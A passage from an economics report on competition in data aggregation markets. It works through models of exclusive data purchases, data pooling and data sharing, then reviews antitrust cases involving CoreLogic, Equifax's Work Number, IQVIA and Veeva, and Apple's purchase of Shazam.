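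Guijarro and colleagues do not derive a general rule for when an incumbent will deter a challenger. They calculate results for chosen values of the costs, s and the curve, and changing any of these can move the boundaries. The direction of the strategic effect depends on whether exclusive data raises or lowers the value of the next shared record, so it can be worked out for other curves. But whether deterrence is worth its cost has to be calculated separately for each market.

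Deterrence also requires a commitment that the challenger can observe and the incumbent can't easily reverse. With an entry cost of $200,000 and s at 1, the incumbent buys 98 million exclusive records but would prefer 66 million once the challenger had given up. If its contract let it cancel the other 32 million, the challenger could expect it to do so and would no longer be deterred. A long licence with no right to cancel therefore deters more convincingly than a monthly subscription, and a secret purchase doesn't deter at all. This makes an exclusive contract's length, termination clauses and publicity evidence about its purpose.

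Finally, the model takes the exclusive source as given. An article in ProMarket argues that exclusive licences between established AI developers and major content owners could entrench those developers in a self-reinforcing cycle. In such deals the incumbent pays for the right to deny rivals a supplier's output. Salop points out that this right is a separate purchase from the output, and that a firm could in principle buy it without wanting any of the output. An incumbent that can pay a producer to refuse the challenger may not need to push up the price of shared data.

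### Making exclusive data more expensive

Guijarro and colleagues conclude that their results would justify regulation to encourage the challenger's entry, and suggest raising the cost of producing exclusive data as one way to do it. This can work in the recalculated model. With an entry cost of $200,000 and s at 1, raising c₀ from 5/6 to 1 cuts the incumbent's profit when it deters entry from $8.8 million to $5.6 million. The incumbent then earns more by accommodating the challenger, $6.5 million, so it lets the challenger in.

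Yet they find that welfare is higher when the incumbent blocks entry than when it accommodates the challenger. Welfare here means the aggregators' revenue minus the costs of producing data and entering the market. It excludes payments between aggregators and producers, which only transfer money. The recalculation gives the same result. Before the increase in c₀, welfare is $22.6 million with the challenger deterred and would be $18.3 million if the incumbent accommodated it. After the increase, the challenger enters and welfare is $15.5 million. If the regulator raised c₀ through a tax, welfare would include the tax revenue but would still be only about $16 million.

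Their explanation is that the model leaves out the market in which aggregators sell their services. If it included customers, a single seller could charge them more than two competing sellers would, and total welfare would be lower under the monopoly. This is a reasonable account of what is missing, but they don't calculate how much harm the model omits. In this example, competition would have to benefit customers by about $7 million more than it cost the aggregators before the proposal did any good. For comparison, the challenger's profit after entry is less than $1 million.

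Because the model omits customers, it also makes deterrence look almost harmless. When the incumbent deters the challenger instead of accommodating it, the exclusive producer's profit rises from $4.5 million to $8.0 million, and the shared producer's profit also rises slightly. The incumbent gains too, so the only party in the model that loses is the challenger, which gives up a profit of about $0.3 million.

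Salop's work suggests another reason welfare is high under deterrence, which is that modest overbuying offsets a dominant buyer's tendency to purchase too little. This can increase efficiency even if the buyer's motive is to exclude a rival. The recalculation supports his view. If nobody could enter, the incumbent would buy 66 million exclusive records and welfare would be $18.3 million, about the same as with the challenger in the market. Welfare rises to $22.6 million only when the incumbent buys 98 million to keep the challenger out. The gain comes from the extra data the incumbent buys because of the threat of entry, not from having a single aggregator.

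Reducing the challenger's entry cost may therefore be a better policy than making data more expensive. With s at 1 and c₀ at 5/6, cutting the entry cost from $500,000 to $200,000 raises welfare from $19.4 million to $22.6 million. The challenger still stays out, but the incumbent has to buy a third more exclusive data to deter it. A further cut would eventually make deterrence too expensive and bring the challenger in, without raising the cost of producing the exclusive data. Guijarro and colleagues do not analyze the more obvious remedy of giving the challenger access to the exclusive producer on the same terms as the incumbent. That would remove the difference between the two aggregators that deterrence depends on, but the incumbent might then buy less from a producer that also served its rival.

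## Checking whether blocking pays when data can be sold twice

The entry model does not cover archives, sensor records or other data that producers can copy and sell to both an incumbent and its rival, because the incumbent can't deprive the rival of this data by buying more of it. The incumbent may still have a reason to keep the rival out, depending on what happens to prices when two firms hold the same data and on what contracts they can write.

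### Why a second buyer may not bid

*Competing Data Intermediaries* (Ichihashi, 2021) studies intermediaries that collect data from a consumer and resell it to a firm. Suppose the firm would earn $100 from the data but would use it in a way that costs the consumer $20, perhaps by charging higher prices. If the consumer could supply only one intermediary, two intermediaries would bid against each other until the consumer was paid $100. The consumer would be $80 better off and the intermediaries would earn nothing.

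When the consumer can supply both, the outcome changes step by step:

1. One intermediary offers $20, just enough to cover the consumer's loss.
2. A second intermediary considers offering $30. The consumer would accept both offers, because the firm's use of the data costs $20 whether it gets them from one intermediary or from two.
3. The two intermediaries would then hold identical data and undercut each other until the resale price fell to zero.
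4. The second intermediary would have paid $30 for something it could not sell, so it makes no competing offer.
5. The first intermediary resells the data for $100 and keeps $80, as much as it would earn with no competitor at all.

The second intermediary is blockaded, meaning it stays out without any action by the incumbent, so an investigator looking for exclusionary conduct would find none. Ichihashi shows that an intermediary can keep its monopoly even when a competitor could collect the same data with less harm to consumers, as long as the incumbent's product is worth the most to buyers and the products are similar. A challenger whose only advantage is better privacy may therefore fail.

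Competition helps the consumer more when the firm's use of the data benefits the consumer. If that use were worth $20 to the consumer, a monopolist could charge $20 for its service, but competition would drive that fee to zero. The consumer would keep the $20 but still get none of the firm's $100.

These results depend on duplicates being worthless. If two aggregators use the same records for different products, such as targeted advertising and fraud detection, both can sell the records, so both may collect them. Ichihashi also focuses on the outcomes best for the intermediaries. When the intermediaries choose their offers at random, the consumer gets part of the total gain, but never more than half.

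Supplying a second buyer also has to be easy. Suppose supplying each intermediary takes the consumer effort worth $5, and the payment is a free service, such as a map. The incumbent now has to offer a service worth $25. Its monopoly is safe if a consumer who took a challenger's better service would still use the incumbent's, since both would then hold the data. If the incumbent's service would still add 30% of its value, or $7.50, the consumer would use both. If it would add only 10%, or $2.50, the consumer would drop it, and the intermediaries could end up bidding for the data as if only one of them could have it. With these numbers, the boundary in Ichihashi's formula is 20%. A publisher with a finished archive is closer to the first case, and a specialist who writes new answers for each customer is closer to the second.

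Even intermediaries that collect different data can affect what producers are paid. In another of Ichihashi's examples, a leak would cost a consumer $20 on average, but only if the firm held both location and financial data. A single intermediary that collects both pays the consumer $20. If two intermediaries collect one kind each, both have to pay $20, because adding either one's data to the other's exposes the consumer to the full loss. A merger between them would halve the consumer's income without changing what the firm receives.

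### Why a producer would accept an exclusive contract

So far, the intermediaries could not make payment depend on whom else the consumer supplied. When Ichihashi lets them do so, each offers the full $100 if the consumer supplies nobody else. The consumer accepts one offer and ends up $80 better off instead of breaking even. Exclusivity keeps the resale price at $100, and competition for the exclusive contract passes that money to the consumer. A ban on exclusive contracts would cut the payment from $100 to $20 in this model, so data producers may have good reason to defend such contracts.

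They would have less reason to do so if only the incumbent could afford to bid. It would then have to pay only slightly more than the producer could earn elsewhere. The buyer also has to know whom its producers supply. In a version with many consumers, Ichihashi assumes that intermediaries can see how much data their rivals hold but not whose it is. The intermediaries therefore cannot punish a consumer for supplying a rival, and payments are low again. A newspaper's licences are easier to check than the habits of millions of app users, so exclusivity should be more common with large, identifiable producers.

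A producer that sells exclusively also gives up its other sales. Suppose an archive would raise an aggregator's annual profit by $100 million if no competitor had it, but by only $40 million if a competitor with the same customers also had it. The producer could collect at most $80 million from the two aggregators, so an exclusive sale can bring in more. If the aggregators had different customers, each might gain the full $100 million, and selling to only one would halve the producer's income. *Superstar Exclusivity in Two-Sided Markets* (Carroni, Madio and Shekhar, 2024) studies a related decision by star suppliers such as the podcaster Joe Rogan, who took his show exclusively to Spotify under a contract worth millions.

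Exclusivity can also give aggregators more reason to pay for better data. *Competitive Statistical Estimation with Strategic Data Sources* (Westenbroek, Dong and colleagues, 2019) models aggregators that pay the same sources to take more care. Because the sources supply everyone, each aggregator benefits from what the others pay. The model has either no equilibrium or infinitely many, which differ in how the aggregators split the payments. The paper identifies conditions under which all of these equilibria are inefficient.

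For example, suppose that more careful labelling costs $5 million and is worth $6 million to an aggregator, but that the aggregator loses $3 million if a competitor's data improve too. Neither aggregator would pay for the work alone if both received the results, but one with an exclusive contract would. An aggregator could use this argument to defend exclusivity, although Westenbroek and colleagues do not propose it as the remedy. An investigator could test the defence by checking whether the producer's work improved after the contract began.

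### When aggregators prefer to sell together

Two aggregators that already hold different datasets can sell them separately or pool them and sell the combined dataset. *Data brokers co-opetition* (Gu, Madio and Reggiani, 2021) models this choice for two data brokers and one buyer. The brokers first decide whether to pool, which requires both to agree. They then set prices, and the buyer chooses what to buy.

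Suppose each dataset alone is worth $1 million to the buyer and merging them costs nothing. The table shows what the brokers earn for three values of the merged data. The last column, derived from their prices, shows how much one broker would gain if the other and its data disappeared.

| Value of the merged data | Price each broker charges separately | Joint income, separate | Joint income, pooled | One broker's gain if the other disappears |
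|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.0 million (duplicates) | 0 | 0 | $1.0 million | $1.0 million |
| $1.6 million (subadditive) | $0.6 million | $1.2 million | $1.6 million | $0.4 million |
| $2.4 million (superadditive) | $1.0–1.4 million | $2.4 million | $2.4 million | None, or a loss of up to $0.4 million |

If the two datasets together are worth $1.6 million to the buyer, each broker can charge only what its dataset adds to the other, which is $0.6 million. If a broker asked for $0.7 million, the buyer would do better with the other dataset alone. When the brokers sell separately, the buyer therefore keeps $0.4 million. Pooling transfers that amount to the brokers without creating any value.

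When the buyer would pay $2.4 million for both datasets, each dataset makes the other more valuable, and neither broker has to undercut the other. Any two prices that add up to $2.4 million are an equilibrium, as long as neither is below $1 million. The brokers already collect everything the buyer would pay, so pooling would not increase their combined revenue. Economies of scope therefore weaken the motive to pool, although they are the usual argument for it.

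Complementary datasets also weaken the motive to block. A broker whose dataset complements another broker's wants that broker in the market, because a buyer who has both datasets will pay more for each. But this protects a challenger only if the challenger has data that the incumbent can't get. If the challenger's producers would sell the incumbent a copy, the incumbent could offer both datasets itself. The challenger's dataset would then add nothing for a buyer that dealt with the incumbent, and its price would fall toward zero.

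The cost of merging the data complicates the comparison. Suppose merging costs the buyer $0.3 million but would cost the brokers only $0.1 million. With superadditive data worth $2.4 million, the brokers earn $2.1 million separately and $2.3 million together, and the $0.2 million difference is the saving in merging costs. With subadditive data worth $1.6 million, pooling raises their joint income by $0.9 million, from $0.6 million to $1.5 million. Only $0.2 million of this is a saving, and the other $0.7 million comes from the buyer.

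Brokers can profit from pooling even when it wastes money. If the buyer could merge the subadditive datasets for free while the brokers would spend $0.3 million, the brokers would still earn $1.3 million by pooling, compared with $1.2 million by selling separately. An authority should therefore ask the parties to a data pool for the buyer's merging costs as well as their own.

Brokers may also fail to form a pool that would raise their total earnings. In the earlier case where the brokers merge more cheaply, suppose the merged data are worth $3 million. The brokers would earn a total of $2.7 million separately and $2.9 million together. If they split the pool's income equally, each gets $1.45 million. A broker that expects to earn $1.7 million of the $2.7 million by selling alone would refuse. Gu and colleagues note that the brokers could avoid this by bargaining over the shares, but that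 negotiating every deal may be expensive.

The result for superadditive data also requires the brokers to know what the buyer will pay. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that without this knowledge, separate sellers of complements charge too much, because each ignores how its high price reduces the other's sales. Suppose neither dataset is useful alone, and the pair is worth between zero and $12 million to the buyer, with every value equally likely. Two separate sellers would charge $4 million each, make a sale a third of the time and earn an average of $2.7 million between them. A single seller would charge $6 million for the pair, make a sale half the time and earn an average of $3 million. Pooling therefore benefits the buyer as well as the sellers in this case, because it lowers the total price from $8 million to $6 million.

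Whether two datasets are complements depends on what the buyer already has. In an example from Gu and colleagues, one broker holds data A and B, the other holds B and C, and the buyer already has A and C. Each broker can add only B, so their datasets are duplicates for this buyer, although a buyer with no data might find them complementary. The same two brokers might compete for one customer and pool their data for another, so an investigator has to classify the data separately for each buyer.

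### Paying producers that also use the result

Brokers sell to outsiders, but an aggregator's customers can also be the producers who supply its data. Calzolari and colleagues study factories that supply machine data and receive an analysis of the pooled data in return. Each factory's data help the others, but factories ignore this benefit when deciding how much to supply, so they would supply too little even if the analysis were free.

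An aggregator can correct this by charging factories different prices. Suppose it costs each of two factories $2 million to supply its data, and the analysis is worth $10 million to one and $1 million to the other. The aggregator has to pay the second factory at least $1 million, but it can charge the first up to $8 million. If the first factory could make $4 million by analyzing its own data, it would pay at most $4 million. Calzolari and colleagues find that when producers can analyze their own data, the aggregator may prefer a group of small, similar producers and leave out larger ones.

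Producers that fear leaks may insist on anonymity, which makes it harder for the aggregator to offer each a different price. The aggregator then avoids pooling data from dissimilar producers, and the market can break down altogether. This limits economies of scope, since dissimilar sources often add the most to each other.

Competition between the producers has a similar effect. A factory whose data improve a close competitor's product may lose sales, so it will want more money for its data. If competition is too intense, the pool excludes some factories or collapses. The aggregator prefers factories that are neither close competitors nor in unrelated markets, and the degree of competition it prefers differs from what would be best for society. The aggregator can also help competing factories coordinate at their customers' expense. A small pool may therefore result from competition among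 producers, even if the aggregator isn't trying to exclude a challenger.

The version published in 2025 in *Management Science* also covers several competing aggregators. According to its abstract, Calzolari and colleagues find significant inefficiencies and market failures across the markets they study, which include this one. They assume that a factory using several aggregators at once adds up their scores. A positive score means that a part works, so if three analyses rate a part at −0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the total is 0.4 and the factory keeps it.

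A second aggregator can be useful even if it has exactly the same data, because different training methods can produce different models. Identical raw data sell for nothing in Ichihashi's model, but two analyses of the data may still sell for a positive price. A firm with the same sources therefore has something to gain by entering a market for predictions, so an aggregator may face more competition from such a firm if it sells predictions than if it sells records.

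### Sharing the analysis instead of the data

An aggregator can also decide whether its participants see each other's data. *Data sharing or analytics sharing?* (Carballa-Smichowski, Lefouili and colleagues, 2025) compares a platform that gives firms access to the pooled data with one that keeps the data and returns only results. Its examples are Snowflake, a cloud company that mainly helps firms share data, and Databricks, which concentrates on analysis. In medicine, the US research network PCORnet runs researchers' questions on hospitals' data and returns only the answers.

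Suppose two hospitals have 100 records each and contribute 60 each to a platform. With data sharing, each hospital can analyze 160 records, its own 100 and the other's 60. With analytics sharing, the platform analyzes only the 120 contributed records, but there are fewer copies of the data and so fewer places it can leak from. If each record analyzed is worth $1,000 to a hospital, data sharing is worth $40,000 more to each hospital before counting the added risk of leaks. If the expected cost of leaks under analytics sharing is $30,000 per hospital, the platform should choose analytics sharing only if data sharing would raise that cost above $70,000.

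Carballa-Smichowski and colleagues prove the general version of this result, in which the model determines the amounts contributed. The security advantage has to be greater when firms have more data of their own, because analytics sharing then leaves more of it unused. A platform is more likely to choose analytics sharing if it has to offer everyone the same public terms, and less likely to if it can make secret individual deals.

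Sharing only analyses usually attracts more data than sharing the pooled data itself. A hospital that can see the pooled data benefits from the other hospital's records whether or not it contributes its own, so only the platform's payment gives it a reason to contribute. When it receives only an analysis, contributing more records also improves that analysis. The proof assumes that the datasets do not complement each other too strongly, which the researchers consider consistent with most measurements of returns to data. An aggregator that claimed very large economies of scope could not use this result to justify keeping the data to itself.

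If firms use the data mainly to improve their products, both consumers and the platform prefer analytics sharing once it is secure enough. If firms use it mainly to charge each customer as much as possible, consumers are better off with data sharing because firms contribute less data under it.

The model has only one platform, so it does not cover entry by competitors. But analytics sharing would make one kind of entry harder, because participants that receive only results can't use the pooled data to start a competing aggregator. They could still supply their own data to a challenger, unless their contracts forbid it. An investigator should therefore examine the security argument for withholding pooled data separately from any ban on participants supplying their own data to others.

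### Selling part of the data to a competitor

*Selling Data to a Competitor* (Gradwohl and Tennenholtz, 2023) shows that a firm with valuable customer data can gain by selling some of it to a competitor. In the paper's model, two shops stand at opposite ends of a street, with customers spread evenly between them. Suppose walking the whole street costs a customer $64, and only the incumbent knows where each customer lives. The incumbent can then offer everyone a personal price, while the challenger has to charge everyone the same.

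Without a sale of data, the challenger charges $32 and serves only the quarter of the street nearest to it. Averaged over all customers, it earns $8 per customer and the incumbent earns $36. If the incumbent sold all its data, both shops would offer personal prices and compete for every customer. Each would earn $16 per customer before any payment for the data, so their total would fall from $44 to $32. No price for the data could make both shops better off, so the incumbent would refuse to sell.

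Now suppose the incumbent sells data only about customers who live between a quarter and three-eighths of the way along the street from the challenger. These customers live nearer to the challenger but currently buy from the incumbent. The challenger can use the data to win them with personal prices. Averaged as before, the challenger gains $3 and the incumbent loses $1, so both benefit if the challenger pays between $1 and $3 for the data. Customers also gain $1 in total, and nobody on the street is worse off.

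The shops could do even better at customers' expense. If the incumbent shares data about everyone in the challenger's half of the street, the challenger no longer needs its single price to attract them. It can set that price very high, which leaves customers in the incumbent's half with no good alternative. If each customer values the product at $130, the shops' total profit rises to $73 and customers' average gain from buying falls from $66 to $41. Of several possible outcomes, this is the most profitable for the shops, and the incumbent profits from sharing the data even if it gives it away. Gradwohl and Tennenholtz suggest letting firms share data only about customers who have agreed, which can lead to the sale that harms nobody.

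A competitor's access to some of an incumbent's data therefore does not prove that the market is competitive. However, the mechanism requires data that identify customers and let firms set personal prices, so a licence to train a model on old newspaper articles would not have this effect.

In *The Strategic Value of Data Sharing in Interdependent Markets*, Bhargava, Dubus and colleagues (2026) find that a small specialist can profit from sharing data with a larger rival, even for free, for a reason that does not involve personal prices. The large company is strong in its own market and enters the specialist's. Data from the specialist's customers would improve the large company's main product. If the specialist keeps the data, each customer the large company wins brings it both a sale and new data. If the specialist shares the data, the large company gains less from winning a customer because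 it already has the data, so it invests less in the specialist's market. Customers can lose from the weaker competition and lower investment.

### Predicting the conduct

The table combines these results with the entry model. "Same customers" means the aggregators sell to the same buyers. The predictions assume each firm acts in its own interest and no regulator intervenes. The row for nonrival data and different customers is an extrapolation from evidence on platforms whose participants do not compete with each other.

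| Can producers supply both aggregators? | How the aggregators' data relate | Same customers? | Most likely conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (rival) | Either | No | Larger exclusive purchases to raise the challenger's costs, if more data still make the next record more valuable; otherwise accommodation |
| No (rival) | Either | Yes | Exclusive supply to the highest bidder, with producers receiving most of the gain if several aggregators can bid |
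| Yes (nonrival) | Either | No | Sharing, either of the data or of the analysis |
| Yes (nonrival) | Substitutes | Yes | Joint sale or merger; an exclusive contract if the buyer can check whom the producer supplies |
| Yes (nonrival) | Complements, with each aggregator holding data the other can't get | Yes | Separate sales; joint sale or merger if it lowers merging costs or the sellers don't know the buyer's value |
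| Yes (nonrival) | The challenger would receive a copy of the incumbent's customer data | Yes, with personal prices | Refusal to sell all the data, but sale of a selected part |

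## Looking for scope economies and exclusion among data brokers

Data brokers combined records about people and property long before anyone trained a language model on web text. Their history is the closest thing to field evidence on whether combining sources gives an aggregator a measurable advantage, and whether aggregators have used such an advantage to keep rivals out.

### Where brokers get their data

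In December 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces both competition and consumer protection law, ordered nine data brokers, including Acxiom, Datalogix and CoreLogic, to give it information about their business. The resulting report, *Data Brokers*, described sources ranging from shop purchases and social media to warranty cards and magazine subscriptions. One broker held 700 billion data elements (FTC, 2014), or about 2,200 per person if spread evenly across the US population. Brokers combined online and offline records to infer things nobody had told them, such as a person's religion or health.

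Seven of the nine brokers in the study had shared data with another of the nine, and the report found that the nine got most of their data from other brokers rather than from the original source. A broker could therefore combine data from several sources by buying copies, without owning the sources.

This trade also makes the number of suppliers a poor measure of variety. Suppose a manufacturer sells its warranty card data to three brokers, and a fourth broker buys it from all three. The fourth broker has three suppliers but only one source, so if a customer wrote the wrong age on the card, the error arrives three times and looks like confirmation. An investigator should trace each dataset to its origin before counting it as another source.

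The FTC was studying transparency and privacy, so it recorded what data brokers held and where they got it. It did not test how much each additional source improved a profile.

### How accurate the profiles are

Brokers sell advertisers "audiences", groups of online profiles labelled, for example, as men aged 25 to 54 or people interested in sport. *How effective is third-party consumer profiling?* (Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield, 2019) reports three field tests of whether these labels were right, covering more than 90 audiences from 19 brokers. Quality varied greatly. Compared with picking people at random, the brokers' profiles raised the share of people who had a single desired attribute by between 0% and 77% on average. If 20% of the population had the attribute, between 20% and 35% of an audience would have it. When advertisers also used software that optimizes who sees an advertisement,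 the average improvement was 123%, which would bring the share to about 45%.

An advertiser that buys the audience reaches 1.77 times as many of the right people per advertisement, so the purchase is worthwhile only if the data add less than 77% to the cost of showing the advertisement. The data are therefore worth up to $1.54 per thousand views for space that costs $2 per thousand, and up to $15.40 for space that costs $20. Neumann and colleagues found that brokers' audiences were often a poor buy except for more expensive placements.

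*Data Deserts and Black Boxes* (Neumann, Tucker and colleagues, 2024) used five field tests and 15 brokers to find out whose profiles were accurate. People with higher incomes were more likely to have a profile, and their profiles were more likely to be accurate. The researchers linked this to the breadth of a person's digital footprint, meaning time spent online and number of devices owned. This fits the idea that more kinds of data about a person improve prediction, although richer people may also be easier to profile for other reasons.

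Differences between brokers, including their profiling methods, explained almost none of the variation in accuracy. They did help to explain who had a profile, partly because brokers had different networks and partners, which affected how many people they covered.

This result could mean that combining sources improves accuracy very little, or that the brokers all combine much the same sources, since they buy from one another. In the second case, economies of scope could be large and still give no broker an advantage over the others. Neither study distinguishes between these explanations, because both tested finished profiles. An investigator with access to a broker's systems could do so by using the merger test described earlier to compare each source alone with all of them together, on people whose attributes are known from a survey.

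### National property records

The best-documented competition case about aggregated data concerns public property records in the US. County offices keep assessor records, which describe each property and its taxable value, and recorder records, which list sales, mortgages and liens. An aggregator gathers both kinds from across the country, standardizes them and licenses them in bulk to customers such as lenders and property websites. In 2013 CoreLogic agreed to pay $661 million for a group of businesses that included DataQuick, one of its two national competitors. The other was Black Knight.

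DataQuick was both a competitor and a customer of CoreLogic. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Agreement Containing Consent Order to Aid Public Comment*, DataQuick had acquired a stock of historical records through an earlier acquisition, but since 2004 it had obtained most of its new records from CoreLogic under a licence that let it resell them. It resold them at lower prices and on less restrictive terms than either of its rivals offered.

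The FTC objected that the merger would leave only two national suppliers, which could coordinate more easily, and that CoreLogic could raise prices on its own. It expected no new entrant, because customers wanted several years of historical data and collecting it would cost too much. The FTC's *Complaint* also says that customers could not combine data from regional suppliers into a national dataset, because the combined data would not give them "the required geographic scope".

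"Scope" there means coverage. Adding counties adds more rows of the same kind, so the advantage the FTC described came mainly from scale, and from a stock of old records that would be expensive for a newcomer to rebuild. The product also had some scope in the other sense, because it joined a property's physical description to its sales and mortgages. Inman (2014) reported that the dataset had hundreds of fields for each parcel of land. But the FTC's case did not depend on the number of fields, and the FTC did not estimate the value of joining them in either its complaint or its analysis.

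The old licence also limits how much saving could be attributed to the merger. CoreLogic and DataQuick had relied on a single collection for most new records since 2004, so the licence already saved them most of the cost of collecting the same records twice.

According to the FTC, CoreLogic licensed its data to a competitor, DataQuick, because DataQuick owned historical records and so "could credibly threaten to enter" without a licence. Suppose a third seller would earn $8 million a year before paying for data and would reduce CoreLogic's profit by $10 million. If DataQuick could collect new records itself for $6 million, it would still earn $2 million. CoreLogic would lose the $10 million with or without a licence, so it would gain from any licence fee that exceeded the cost of delivering the data.

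A newcomer without historical records, however, can enter only with a licence. If the records cost $40 million to assemble, it would need 20 years to recover that sum from earnings of $2 million a year. It would offer at most $8 million a year for a licence, and CoreLogic would refuse because it would lose $10 million by granting one. An incumbent may therefore withhold data that can be copied at almost no cost because the challenger is too weak to threaten entry without them.

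### The compulsory licence in practice

The FTC let the merger proceed on condition that CoreLogic license the data to RealtyTrac, a company that ran a website for foreclosed homes. For at least five years, RealtyTrac was to receive historical and new records of the "same scope and quality" as DataQuick had used, with the right to resell them in bulk. CoreLogic also had to provide technical support, let RealtyTrac hire former DataQuick employees and allow certain DataQuick customers to end their contracts early if they switched to RealtyTrac.

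The licence restored a third seller while keeping the saving from collecting the data only once. The FTC (2014) acknowledged that a licence was an unusual remedy for a merger, but this one reproduced the way DataQuick had been competing. RealtyTrac would keep permanent rights to everything it received, so when the licence ended it would own years of historical records, the asset that had made DataQuick's threat to enter credible.

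CoreLogic was supposed to start supplying new data by late May 2014, and it reported that it was delivering everything required. But according to the FTC's *Order to Show Cause and Order Modifying Order*, RealtyTrac soon found gaps and kept finding more for at least two years. CoreLogic answered requests for particular missing items but never identified the full set of data that DataQuick had used. RealtyTrac had to spend its own money looking for the gaps, and its reputation with customers suffered.

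DataQuick had licensed some of the missing data from other companies. CoreLogic promised to supply these data, then said it had no right to pass them on and offered to introduce RealtyTrac to the owners instead. A compulsory licence can cover only data that the licensor is allowed to share, so an aggregator that has combined many suppliers' data may be able to pass on much less than it sells.

RealtyTrac also received a model that estimates home values from the records. In 2015 CoreLogic stopped the model's usual independent testing without telling RealtyTrac, which later discovered a serious fault. The records were of limited use without knowing how DataQuick had processed them and delivered them to customers, and the FTC found that CoreLogic's information about this was incomplete too.

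CoreLogic denied breaking the order but agreed in 2018 to extend the licence by three years, meet defined service standards and follow a detailed technical plan for the transfer. When one member of the public asked for severe penalties, the FTC replied in its *Commission Discussion of Public Comments* (2018) that it would not seek civil penalties. In the same document, it told other critics that RealtyTrac had entered the market.

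The restrictions on CoreLogic had ended by December 2020, more than three years before the original order was due to expire. *FTC Offers Competing Views On Past CoreLogic Deal Fixes* (Perlman, 2020) reports that a Democratic commissioner called the affair a "fiasco" and two Republican commissioners called it a success. Both descriptions have some support, because RealtyTrac, which had become ATTOM, was established as a competitor but for years had received less than the order required. No published comparison shows whether customers paid less, or got better data, than they would have if the FTC had blocked the merger.

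*CoreLogic case illustrates partisan differences on merger settlements* (Ebersole, 2020) reports that the Democratic commissioner, Rohit Chopra, wanted the FTC to consider "crown jewel" provisions, which require a company that fails to comply fully to sell additional assets. This would address a weakness in the original settlement, which made RealtyTrac depend on a competitor that gained from every late or incomplete delivery. A simpler precaution would be to have a technical expert list every data field and check the right to sublicense it before the merger closes. The FTC's monitor hired a technical assistant only in February 2015, about nine months after deliveries should have begun.

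ATTOM has stayed in business since the licence ended. In August 2022 it bought Estated, another company that licenses property data (ATTOM, 2022). CoreLogic, which renamed itself Cotality in March 2025, publishes a page comparing its products with ATTOM's. Cotality advertises data taken directly from the listing services that estate agents share, and says it relies on "more than public records". This is a claim to economies of scope, but the page is marketing material and provides no measurements of them.

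In an earlier case, the FTC tried to sustain a competitor that collected its own data. When CoStar, the largest US provider of commercial property information, bought LoopNet for $860 million in 2012, the FTC required the sale of LoopNet's stake in a smaller competitor, Xceligent. It also imposed conditions on CoStar's conduct to make entry and expansion easier, according to The Habitat Group (2012). CoStar sued Xceligent in 2016 for copying its photographs and listings, and Xceligent went bankrupt the following year. Two cases in different markets are not enough to show that a licence works better than a sale, but Xceligent had to pay for research that a licensee could have shared.

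### Payroll records under exclusive contracts

Mortgage lenders must confirm that applicants have the jobs and incomes they report. Many use The Work Number, a database that the credit bureau Equifax assembles from the records of employers and payroll companies. According to company disclosures cited by Fideres, an economic consultancy, the database holds 751 million employment records for about 138 million people, or 84% of US nonfarm payroll employment. Exclusive arrangements cover more than 40% of the records.

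Two lenders, Greystone Mortgage and First Financial Lending, sued Equifax in May 2024. They argue that it has locked up sources of data, preventing other verification services from getting the same information, according to Fidelity's *Equifax must face antitrust lawsuit over verification services*. Equifax defended its platform, but in February 2025 a federal judge in Pennsylvania refused to dismiss the case. That ruling means only that the allegations, if true, could amount to a violation. A year later the judge rejected Equifax's attempt to move the dispute to arbitration, according to Law360's *GREYSTONE MORTGAGE, INC. et al v. EQUIFAX WORKFORCE SOLUTIONS LLC et al*. The judge called Equifax's decision to add an arbitration clause after the lawsuit began "too clever by half".

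Most of the advantage alleged here comes from exclusive access. One person's payslip doesn't help verify another person's income, so for applicants with a single job, adding employers to the database adds records but creates no economies of scope. Suppose a lender has 1,000 such applicants, The Work Number covers 840 of them, and exclusive contracts cover 40% of those, or 336. A challenger could then verify at most 664 applicants, even if it signed up every other employer in the country. The lender could use the challenger for those 664 and Equifax for the other 336, for whom Equifax would face no competition.

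Scope matters more for applicants who have changed jobs, because a lender that wants a full work history needs the records from every employer. The database holds more than five records per person on average. The same exclusive contracts do more harm to a rival when records complement each other in this way. If 40% of records are exclusive, independently across jobs, a challenger with all the remaining records could complete 60% of single-job histories but only 36% of two-job histories (0.6 × 0.6).

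The published figures show how much Equifax covers, but not how exclusivity affects prices. An investigator could compare what lenders pay to verify workers whose records are exclusive with what they pay for other workers, and check whether any gap appeared when the contracts began. The contracts should also show how much of the income goes to the payroll companies. The theory of exclusive supply predicts that they receive most of it when several aggregators can bid. If they do, a ban on exclusivity would hurt them even if it helped lenders.

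### Health data and a rival's software

IQVIA sells drug companies data on prescriptions and doctors, as well as software for managing their dealings with doctors. Veeva sells competing software and also sells data. In 2017 IQVIA sued Veeva, accusing it of misusing IQVIA's data to improve Veeva's own. Veeva countersued, alleging that IQVIA had abused a monopoly by restricting customers' use of IQVIA's data with Veeva's software. According to Bates White, a consultancy whose expert worked for Veeva, the claims included tying, or making the sale of one product depend on the purchase of another.

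Suppose a drug company gets $10 million of value from IQVIA's data, $6 million from Veeva's software and $5 million from IQVIA's software. If it can load the data into either program, it chooses Veeva's. If IQVIA allows the data only in its own software, the company chooses between $15 million of value from IQVIA's data and software and $6 million from Veeva's software alone, so it picks IQVIA even though Veeva's software is better. The company does benefit from using data and software together, but it could get the same benefit with Veeva's software, so IQVIA's advantage over Veeva comes from controlling where the data can be used.

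IQVIA's possible justification, based on its complaint, is that a software supplier that also sells data might copy what its customers load. Whether that risk justified a refusal depends on whether a narrower safeguard, such as audits or a ban on Veeva's data staff seeing the files, would have protected the data. No court decided this, because the companies settled all their disputes in August 2025. They agreed that customers could use either company's data with the other's software and services (IQVIA, 2025). Neither company paid the other damages, and Veeva paid law firms about $31 million, according to HLTH's *IQVIA and Veeva Systems End Eight-Year Legal Battle with Strategic Partnership* (2025). Veeva's expert had written two reports on market power and competitive effects, but no court ruled on how much the restrictions had cost customers.

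A Delaware court ruling from the same month involved a clearer gain from scope. Nielsen was selling its marketing mix modeling business, which estimates how much each kind of advertising adds to sales, to the research company Circana. The business relied on data from NielsenIQ, a consumer research company that had separated from Nielsen in 2021 and competes with Circana. The judge ordered NielsenIQ to keep supplying the business (Bloomberg Government, *Nielsen Gets One Victory, One Settlement in Circana Deal Cases*, 2025). Advertising records and sales records are strong complements here because neither alone can show what an advertisement achieved.

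### Keeping datasets apart

The European Commission has considered scope more directly, in mergers that would combine different facts about the same people. In 2018 it allowed Apple to buy Shazam, an app that identifies songs, without conditions. It concluded that adding Shazam's user data to Apple's would not give Apple a unique advantage, because competitors could obtain similar data. That reasoning holds even if combining the data brings a large gain, as long as competitors can achieve a similar one.

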